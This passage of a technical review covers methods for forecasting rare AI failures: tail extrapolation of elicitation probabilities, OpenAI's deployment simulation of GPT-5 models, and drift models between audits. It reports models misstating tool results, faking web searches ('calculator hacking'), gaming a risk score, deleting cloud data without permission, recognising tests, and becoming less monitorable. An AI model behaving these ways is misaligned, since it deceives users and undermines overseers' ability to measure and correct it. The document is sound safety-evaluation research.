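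To find the forecast, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues print the last line with log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the same method and uses the plus sign.

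Suppose that 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁵. The line through these two points has a = −12.63 and b = −37.77. For one query in 100,000, Q is −2.08, a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. With the printed sign, the same numbers would give 98%, so the published experiments presumably used the correct formula.

On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of ten by the same ratio, which makes the forecasts simpler to calculate. In this example, the exponent goes from −6 to −5, then to −4.17 and −3.47. The table compares these forecasts with those that would follow if the second measurement had been 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

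| Share of queries at or above the value | Second measurement 10⁻⁵ | Second measurement 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% (measured) | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |

Raising one measurement by a factor of 3.2 makes the final forecast about nine times higher. A measurement could easily differ by that much by chance, because the 0.1% level in a test of 1,000 queries depends on the single highest result. Even if the first column were exactly right, about 23% of such tests would have a highest result of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ or more. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces but does not eliminate this sensitivity.

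The forecast for the worst query also differs from the chance of a failure during the period. Suppose the system answers 100,000 queries once each, and the first column is correct. The worst query then has only about a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful output. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives about 0.6% for the top 1% of queries. The other 99% each have a probability below one in a million, but together they could add as much as 10 percentage points to the chance of a failure during the period. The failure rate per query would still be at most about 1.1 in a million, well within a bound of one in 100,000.

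Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold and the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole period, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model generated 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

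For comparison, they also tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Typical queries largely determine that curve, even though only the extreme ones matter for the forecast. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
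| Worst query, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful output, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better on every measure. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

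Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the straight-line method's average error for the worst query by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The log-normal method hardly improved on that task, and its forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold got worse. More data can make the estimate of a curve more precise even when the curve is the wrong one.

For safety, underestimates are more serious than overestimates. The straight line underestimated about half as often as the log-normal method, but it still did so in a third of its forecasts, which is a high share for anyone who wants to use the forecast as an upper limit. The method also gives a single number with no uncertainty range, and Jones and colleagues list adding one as future work. Without a range, the forecast cannot give the probability that a system will stay within its bound.

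To save computation, the researchers usually measured harmfulness by the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, or a key word within it. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences, so this probability may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling estimates in the forecast, which would address this problem.

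Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check with repeated sampling. They sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and looked for the key word anywhere in the answer. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later query would exceed the highest probability in the test gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability was below one half in the test but above one half among the later queries, the forecast predicted the change 75% of the time. These errors are not comparable with those in the main experiments, because the check extrapolated less far and 100 to 500 answers cannot measure very small probabilities.

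Another experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in different jobs and multiple-choice questions about whether the assistant would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For the worst set of instructions on individual questions, the average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude with the straight line and 0.12 with the log-normal method. The two methods performed about equally well on combined groups of ten questions. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in a real task.

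The researchers also tested whether the forecasts were good enough to guide a decision. In 223 settings, they used the forecasts to predict which of two models would generate the more dangerous query with the same amount of computing. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

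### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error into three parts. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, which would remain even if the true relation were a perfect straight line. This part also biases forecasts upward, because on average the method assumes that the highest scores are more common than they are. When the method extrapolates a hundredfold from the ten highest scores, the average forecast is about right for 4.6 times as many queries as the assessor intended. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. The other two parts of the error can easily outweigh this bias, so it is not a reliable safety margin.

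The second part arises when the true relation is curved. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

The third part comes from rare kinds of query that are missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 is especially dangerous. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 queries in deployment will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only ordinary queries. Fitting the line better would not help if scores on ordinary queries carry little information about scores on dangerous ones.

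Schwarzer and Niekum measured the errors on real users' prompts, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each message by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from tests of 44 messages were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. Each factor is the median at the deployment size where that model's forecast did worst, so it is not a typical error. The test sets were also small, and the first word of a reply is a weak measure of its overall harm.

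The errors can also go in the other direction. In a separate analysis of WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among 50,000. On average, the forecasts were too high for four of the five scores they tried, including one for text toxicity, and too low for the fifth. An assessor therefore cannot apply the same correction to every behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, an earlier attempt left the models unable to give usable replies, but a gentler version that changed the model much less reduced the error by a factor of about three. They also warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by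 revealing the password later in its reply, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

### Conditions for relying on a forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because they randomly divided one set of generated queries. Real traffic can differ from test traffic and change over time. A small trial with real users can make the test more representative, but it cannot include uses that people have not yet thought of.

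The choice of prompt distribution affects every estimate of this kind. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, using only prompts and replies. They start with random artificial prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach a probability of about one in 10,000. Their results varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they state that the probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

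Jones and colleagues also assume that users do not adapt to the model's answers. A determined user may send the same query again after a refusal. With an elicitation probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, 2,000 attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one harmful answer. The user may also keep rewording the query, which Angell and colleagues found can raise the probability by several orders of magnitude. Either way, dangerous queries become more common in use than in the test.

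An auditor can imitate such users by searching for queries that cause failures. This can reveal dangers that a random test would miss, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how probable it is. The search may find a query that no user would send, or miss one that many users would.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion in use would require extrapolating by six. At a billion queries, the two lines in the earlier example give worst-query probabilities of about 2% and 16%. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they did not test this, because generating millions or billions of queries to check the forecasts would have been too expensive.

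## Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only against more queries from the same generated set. A stricter check is to forecast how often a model will misbehave with real users, release it, and then count the cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for GPT-5 series models used in ChatGPT. The team works at OpenAI, which develops the models and runs ChatGPT.

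### How deployment simulation works

The researchers replay old conversations with the new model, in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
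4. A grader model labels every reply for each category of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast, which the researchers freeze together with the grader's instructions.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, so the forecast is 25 per 100,000. If it flags 280 of 700,000 real replies after release, the observed rate is 40 per 100,000, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6.

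Because the conversations are real, nobody has to guess the operational distribution or write prompts to represent it. The method instead relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it never did.

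Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers saw the outcomes; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

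### How close the forecasts came

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

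The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
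| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's observed rate, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

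Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, were also more common. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and 7 were too high. All five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates.

A correlation of 0.91 can coexist with a 21-fold error because the correlation mostly reflects differences between categories. GPT-5.4's observed rates ran from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, so any method that predicts that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will correlate well with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, and GPT-5.2's observed rates, used unchanged as a forecast, have one of 0.87. Leaving out calculator hacking raises the published forecasts' correlation only to 0.95. Correlation also ignores any bias that all the forecasts share, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged. An assessor checking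 one behaviour against a limit needs to know the likely error for that behaviour.

The simulation forecasts a rate, and turning this into a probability of staying within a limit requires a record of past errors. If the forecast is half the limit, the actual rate will breach the limit when the forecast is too low by more than a factor of two. Forecasts were too low by that much in 5 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, which suggests about a 75% chance of staying within the limit. But even if the 20 categories were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a breach would run from about 9% to 49%, so this record could not support a figure such as a 99% chance of staying within the limit.

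### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to predict that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

When the observed rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed the test, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7 of 10. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and challenging prompts in 9 of 14, both close to chance.

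The 92% success rate therefore applies only to large changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be large. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the figure in its summary without mentioning that limit. Across all the tracked categories, including the deceptive ones, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

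The preregistered tests asked a harder question, which was whether the forecast rates themselves were more accurate. If the grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

A lower score means that the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The researchers predicted that the simulation would score lower on average than the previous model's rates. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). To calculate this p-value, they reversed the signs of the 20 category differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. Roughly 66% of these combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result.

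This score gives most weight to common behaviours, regardless of how serious they are. The simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counts against it about 40 times as much as its 3.5-fold error on extremism. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. At one stage the researchers mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, and the simulation appeared to be slightly ahead until they corrected the error.

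When rates change little, the previous rate is hard to improve on as a forecast. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An assessor might reasonably use both forecasts and investigate any category where they diverge.

The simulation was more accurate than the estimates from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. In the forecasts they registered in March, before release, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging-prompts estimates (p = 0.13).

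### Environment error and conversation error

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by more than chance can explain. At the observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, but the forecast corresponds to about three.

Williams and colleagues divided each error between two causes. Environment error arises when the simulated setting differs from the real service, for example because a web search returns something different. Conversation error arises when people talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate them, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after release. The forecast's total error is then a product:

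forecast/observed = (forecast/rerun) × (rerun/observed)

The "forecast" is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, and the "rerun" is its simulated rate on its own conversations. The first factor, forecast divided by rerun, is the conversation error. The second, rerun divided by observed rate, is the environment error. If the forecast is 30, the rerun 20 and the observed rate 40, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.75, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast is closer to the observed rate than the rerun is.

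Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from how ChatGPT does, and they have since fixed it.

This is encouraging, because a developer can measure environment error before release by running the current model on its own past conversations. Developers can measure conversation error only after release. Conversation error was modest here, but the models were successive versions of one product with similar uses, and the researchers warn against expecting the same after a large change in capabilities. They also found that, in the median category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions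 may account for some of this. They suggest drawing conversations from the most recent traffic.

The environment is harder to simulate for agents, because their later steps depend on files and services that earlier steps have changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a judge model to pick the real session from each pair. At first, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator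 and the judge over eight rounds, so a new judge may be better at identifying the real sessions.

### Evaluation awareness

A test can understate the failure rate if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each exchange and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested and, separately, for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

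| Sign of awareness | Conventional tests | Real use | Simulated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges the exchange to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate |

The figures for remarks about being tested come from alignment tests, which measure whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. The researchers found no such remarks in tests of ability.

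Simulated conversations resemble real ones because real users wrote them. The separate copy mostly recognised conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Similar averages do not prove that the model behaves the same way in both settings. The monitors can detect only what the model writes in its reasoning, and an average over all conversations could hide a difference in the few that matter most for safety. One commenter on a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, notes that models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. A simulation can also easily differ from the real service in those situations.

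### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot see ChatGPT's private logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Volunteers contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 while using much older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the higher rate of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time.

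*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis, covers five models and 19 categories. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. An estimate of 1 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate of anything from about 0.1 to 11 per 100,000. That range is too wide to show whether a system meets a bound of 1 in 100,000, although the estimates can separate common failures from rare ones.

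Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat has few conversations that involve such work, and in about two-thirds of the sample the user sent no more than two messages. Even so, replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, so old conversations can reveal a fault that first appeared in a new model.

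Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deceptive categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

The researchers also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates conversations to provoke misbehaviour. This supports using public conversations to compare models, but the researchers could not check the estimated rates for the other developers' models because they had no real-use data from those developers. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have been biased towards OpenAI's models.

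### Conversations and failures outside the forecast

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use of the models through other companies' products. The forecasts may not hold in these cases, some of which probably carry different risks.

The study mostly simulates a single reply, but a different reply may change what the user asks next, and a harmful exchange can develop over many turns. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. However, the grader assessed only the final reply, so the trials could not test forecasts of harm to a user over a whole conversation.

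The same grader measured both rates, so even a perfect match between them would not reveal the failures that it misses.

OpenAI says the simulation also cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Bounding a failure rate at one in 100,000 requires roughly 300,000 clean tests, so even 200,000 simulated replies with no flags would not be enough. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

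The search for new kinds of misbehaviour after release has a higher threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. At one in 100,000, there would be seven cases on average and an 83% chance of fewer than ten. The researchers assume that their audit finds every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4.

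OpenAI built the simulation, chose the categories, supplied the graders and studied its own models. The researchers did publish unfavourable results and corrected mistakes that had favoured their method. No outside group appears to have replicated the work, and a full replication would need logs that only OpenAI holds.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, forecast that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before other safeguards acted on them. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases.

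These forecasts could have provided a second test, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had since changed the simulation too much to validate them fairly. A method that keeps improving may never produce enough comparable forecasts to check its calibration.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare simulations of the old and new models, both run on GPT-5.5's conversations. If the environment halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct, but a bias that affects one model more than the other distorts it. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures exclude conversation error, so the full forecasts may be less accurate.

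For coding agents, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use and found an increase of similar size. This agreement is encouraging, although some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of the new model. The judge also mistook simulated sessions for real ones only 42% of the time, down from 49.5% in the earlier study.

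A simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable, meaning that its behaviour is harder to infer from its reasoning and other output. If the graders still rely on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that they no longer recognise.

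## Measurements of change between audits

To estimate the probability that a system stays within its bound until the next audit, an assessor needs a model of how the failure rate drifts and data on how fast it drifts.

### Drift as a random walk

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use the simplest such model. The system has a reliability level that nobody observes directly. Each week the level moves by a random amount that averages zero and has variance q. These movements are independent, so their variances add up. If the assessor's uncertainty about the level has variance P just after an audit, then h weeks later its variance is

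P + qh

For example, an auditor might score a system on a 100-point scale and estimate its level with a standard deviation of 2 points. If q is 1, the variance grows from 4 to 16 over 12 weeks, so the standard deviation doubles to 4 points. The best estimate of the level doesn't change, so an old audit result is easy to mistake for a current one.

A new audit reduces the uncertainty. If the variance was V just before the audit and the audit's own sampling error has variance R, the variance afterwards is

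1/(1/V + 1/R)

With V = 16 and R = 5.33, this gives 4, so the 12-week cycle starts again from where it began.

Frequent audits cost more, while infrequent ones leave the firm acting on older information. Zhang and Esposito assume that acting on an inaccurate estimate costs κ times the variance each week. Drift adds qh/2 to the average variance over an interval of h weeks. If an audit costs c, the weekly cost that depends on h is about

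c/h + κqh/2

This is lowest when

h = √(2c/(κq))

The best interval between audits halves if the variance of the drift quadruples, and doubles if the cost of an audit quadruples. If an audit costs $7,200, κ is $100 and q is 1, the formula gives 12 weeks. The formula assumes that the audit's sampling error is small, and with R = 5.33 the exact calculation gives about 11 weeks.

The formula minimises an average cost, which does not necessarily keep the chance of a breach below a set figure. It also assumes that someone acts on the results. Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation, however accurate, cannot reduce a firm's losses if the firm fixes its repair schedule in advance.

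### The chance of crossing the bound at any time

For a random walk in continuous time with no overall trend, the chance of crossing the bound at some point before the next audit is exactly twice the chance of being beyond it at the end. Every walk that ends beyond the bound must have reached it earlier. From the moment a walk first reaches the bound, it is equally likely to finish on either side. Half of the walks that reach the bound therefore end beyond it, and the other half end back within it. If d is the distance from the current level to the bound, then

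P(crosses within h weeks) = 2 × [1 − Φ(d/√(qh))]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

On a scale where each unit is a tenfold change in the failure rate, a system with a rate of one in a million is 1 unit from a bound of one in 100,000. If qh is 0.1 over 12 weeks, the standard deviation is 0.32, so the rate typically changes by a factor of about two. The table shows the chance of a breach over this interval and others with the same q.

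| Interval | qh | Beyond the bound at the end | Crosses the bound at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0008% |
| 12 weeks | 0.1 | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| 24 weeks | 0.2 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 48 weeks | 0.4 | 5.7% | 11% |

Extending the interval from 12 to 24 weeks makes a breach about 16 times as likely. Doubling q has the same effect, so a modest error in q can change the estimate much more than the choice between the last two columns does.

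These figures apply when the assessor knows the starting level exactly. If the level is uncertain, the ratio between the columns falls slightly below two, because some systems are already beyond the bound when the interval begins. The ratio is also below two if the level moves only in occasional steps.

The ratio can be much higher than two when people repair faults. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) propose a model in which a system switches at random between a normal state and progressively worse ones. In a simple version with two states, a fault might push the system beyond its bound once every 50 weeks and last four weeks, on average. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one breach is 41%, but the chance of being in breach on the day of the next audit is 7%.

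### Five months of scores for an AI interviewer

Zhang and Esposito applied the random-walk model to Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video interviews with job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026 and scored each on nine aspects, such as conversation structure, response delays and audio quality. The average of the nine scores, measured in standard deviations, served as an index of reliability.

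The scores depended heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a second scored about half of each batch from May on. The second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's on the same batches. The raw index was therefore almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito corrected for each reviewer's severity, the rise was 0.10 a month, and the smoothed index gained 0.53 between March and August. A more lenient second reviewer could have masked a decline in the raw scores in the same way.

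A single correction for each reviewer would not be enough, because the second reviewer was stricter on the index but flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session, 2.2 percentage points less often within the same batches. The correction is possible only because the two reviewers' work overlapped, and it cannot detect a gradual change in standards that both reviewers share. Model graders have the same problem, since a new version is in effect a new reviewer.

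To find how long an evaluation stays useful, Zhang and Esposito estimated the movement that the firm's three software releases did not account for. Its standard deviation was 0.086 per week, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.041 to 0.180. They compared this with the largest change they saw around a release, which was 0.20. The variance just after the last batch was about 0.003, so the uncertainty reaches 0.20 after

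(0.20² − 0.003)/0.086² ≈ 5 weeks

After that time without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release had happened, though the old result would still carry some information. Fourteen batches are too few to estimate q well, and the confidence interval for the weekly movement gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks for that time.

The smooth model describes the changes poorly because the index moved in a few steps. The largest was a rise of 0.34 between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest release. When Zhang and Esposito allowed the level to jump then as well as at the releases, their estimate of the remaining drift fell to zero, although the data were still compatible with substantial drift. The five-week figure therefore mostly reflects one event that the firm's records do not explain. Possible causes include an unlogged change by the firm,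 an update by the company that supplies the underlying model, and a different mix of candidates. Part of the step may also come from the reviewer correction. The gap between the reviewers was only 0.53 in the 1 June batch, and using the average gap instead adds about 0.07 to the rise.

An overall index can also improve while serious failures become more common. Around the April release, the index rose by 0.20 and the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The smoothed rate of critical failures was 2.8% in March, 6.3% in May and 2.5% in August, although a recording fault may have caused some of these failures. For a pre-release version of the agent, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the index barely moved because their checklist did not cover what they had noticed.

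After 12 weeks without an evaluation, the forecast of the critical failure rate has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. A normal distribution with that standard deviation, centred on the latest rate of 2.5%, gives a 19% chance that the failure rate is negative, which is impossible. A random walk in the raw rate is therefore unsuitable for calculating the probability of a breach when failures are rare. Modelling the logarithm of the rate avoids negative values.

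Support tickets provide some outside evidence that the agent improved. Between May and September, the ratio of interview-related tickets to tickets about other technical issues fell by about 10% a month. However, the number of interview-related tickets did not fall, and not everyone who experiences a failure complains.

Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's faculty profile, *Professor Mark Esposito*. The firm recruits people for AI training work, so it may benefit from a finding that AI agents need frequent human evaluation. The study does include results unflattering to the firm, such as the rise in critical failures in spring. It covers one agent at one firm, so other systems may drift at very different rates.

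### Gradual drift and sudden updates

If a system changes mainly through sudden updates, the chance of a breach depends on how often updates happen and how large they are. Let λ be the average number of updates per week, and s the probability that an update moves the system beyond its bound. If updates are independent and s stays constant, the chance of at least one such update in h weeks is

1 − e^(−λsh)

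Knowing q is not enough to calculate this. Suppose a system receives one update in every ten audit intervals on average, and each update typically raises or lowers the failure rate by a factor of about ten (a standard deviation of 1 on the tenfold scale). The variance per interval is 0.1, as in the 12-week example of gradual drift, but the risks are very different.

| Bound, relative to the current failure rate | Gradual drift, at the end | Gradual drift, at any time | Sudden updates, at the end | Sudden updates, at any time |
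|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 17% | 34% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Ten times as high | 0.08% | 0.16% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

If the system changes through sudden updates, the gradual model overstates the chance of crossing the nearer bound about ninefold and understates the chance of crossing the farther one tenfold. The second error is more dangerous because it makes a system with an apparently wide safety margin look much safer than it is. The chance that the system is out of bounds at some point is also almost the same as the chance that it is out of bounds at the end, since it usually stays where the last update left it.

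### Changes behind a fixed model name

Many firms build products on a language model hosted by another company, which can change the model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (online connections to hosted models) for more than four months. The researchers tracked the probabilities each model gave to its next word or word fragment. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 15% of the total. They had no record of actual changes to check against, and they flagged only large, unusual shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

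This study gives a rough estimate of the rate of updates, but not of the probability that an update causes a breach. The chance of a breach over the study period would be about 1% if one change in 20 pushed a system beyond its bound, and about 9% if one in two did. A shift in word probabilities does not show whether harmful outputs became more common.

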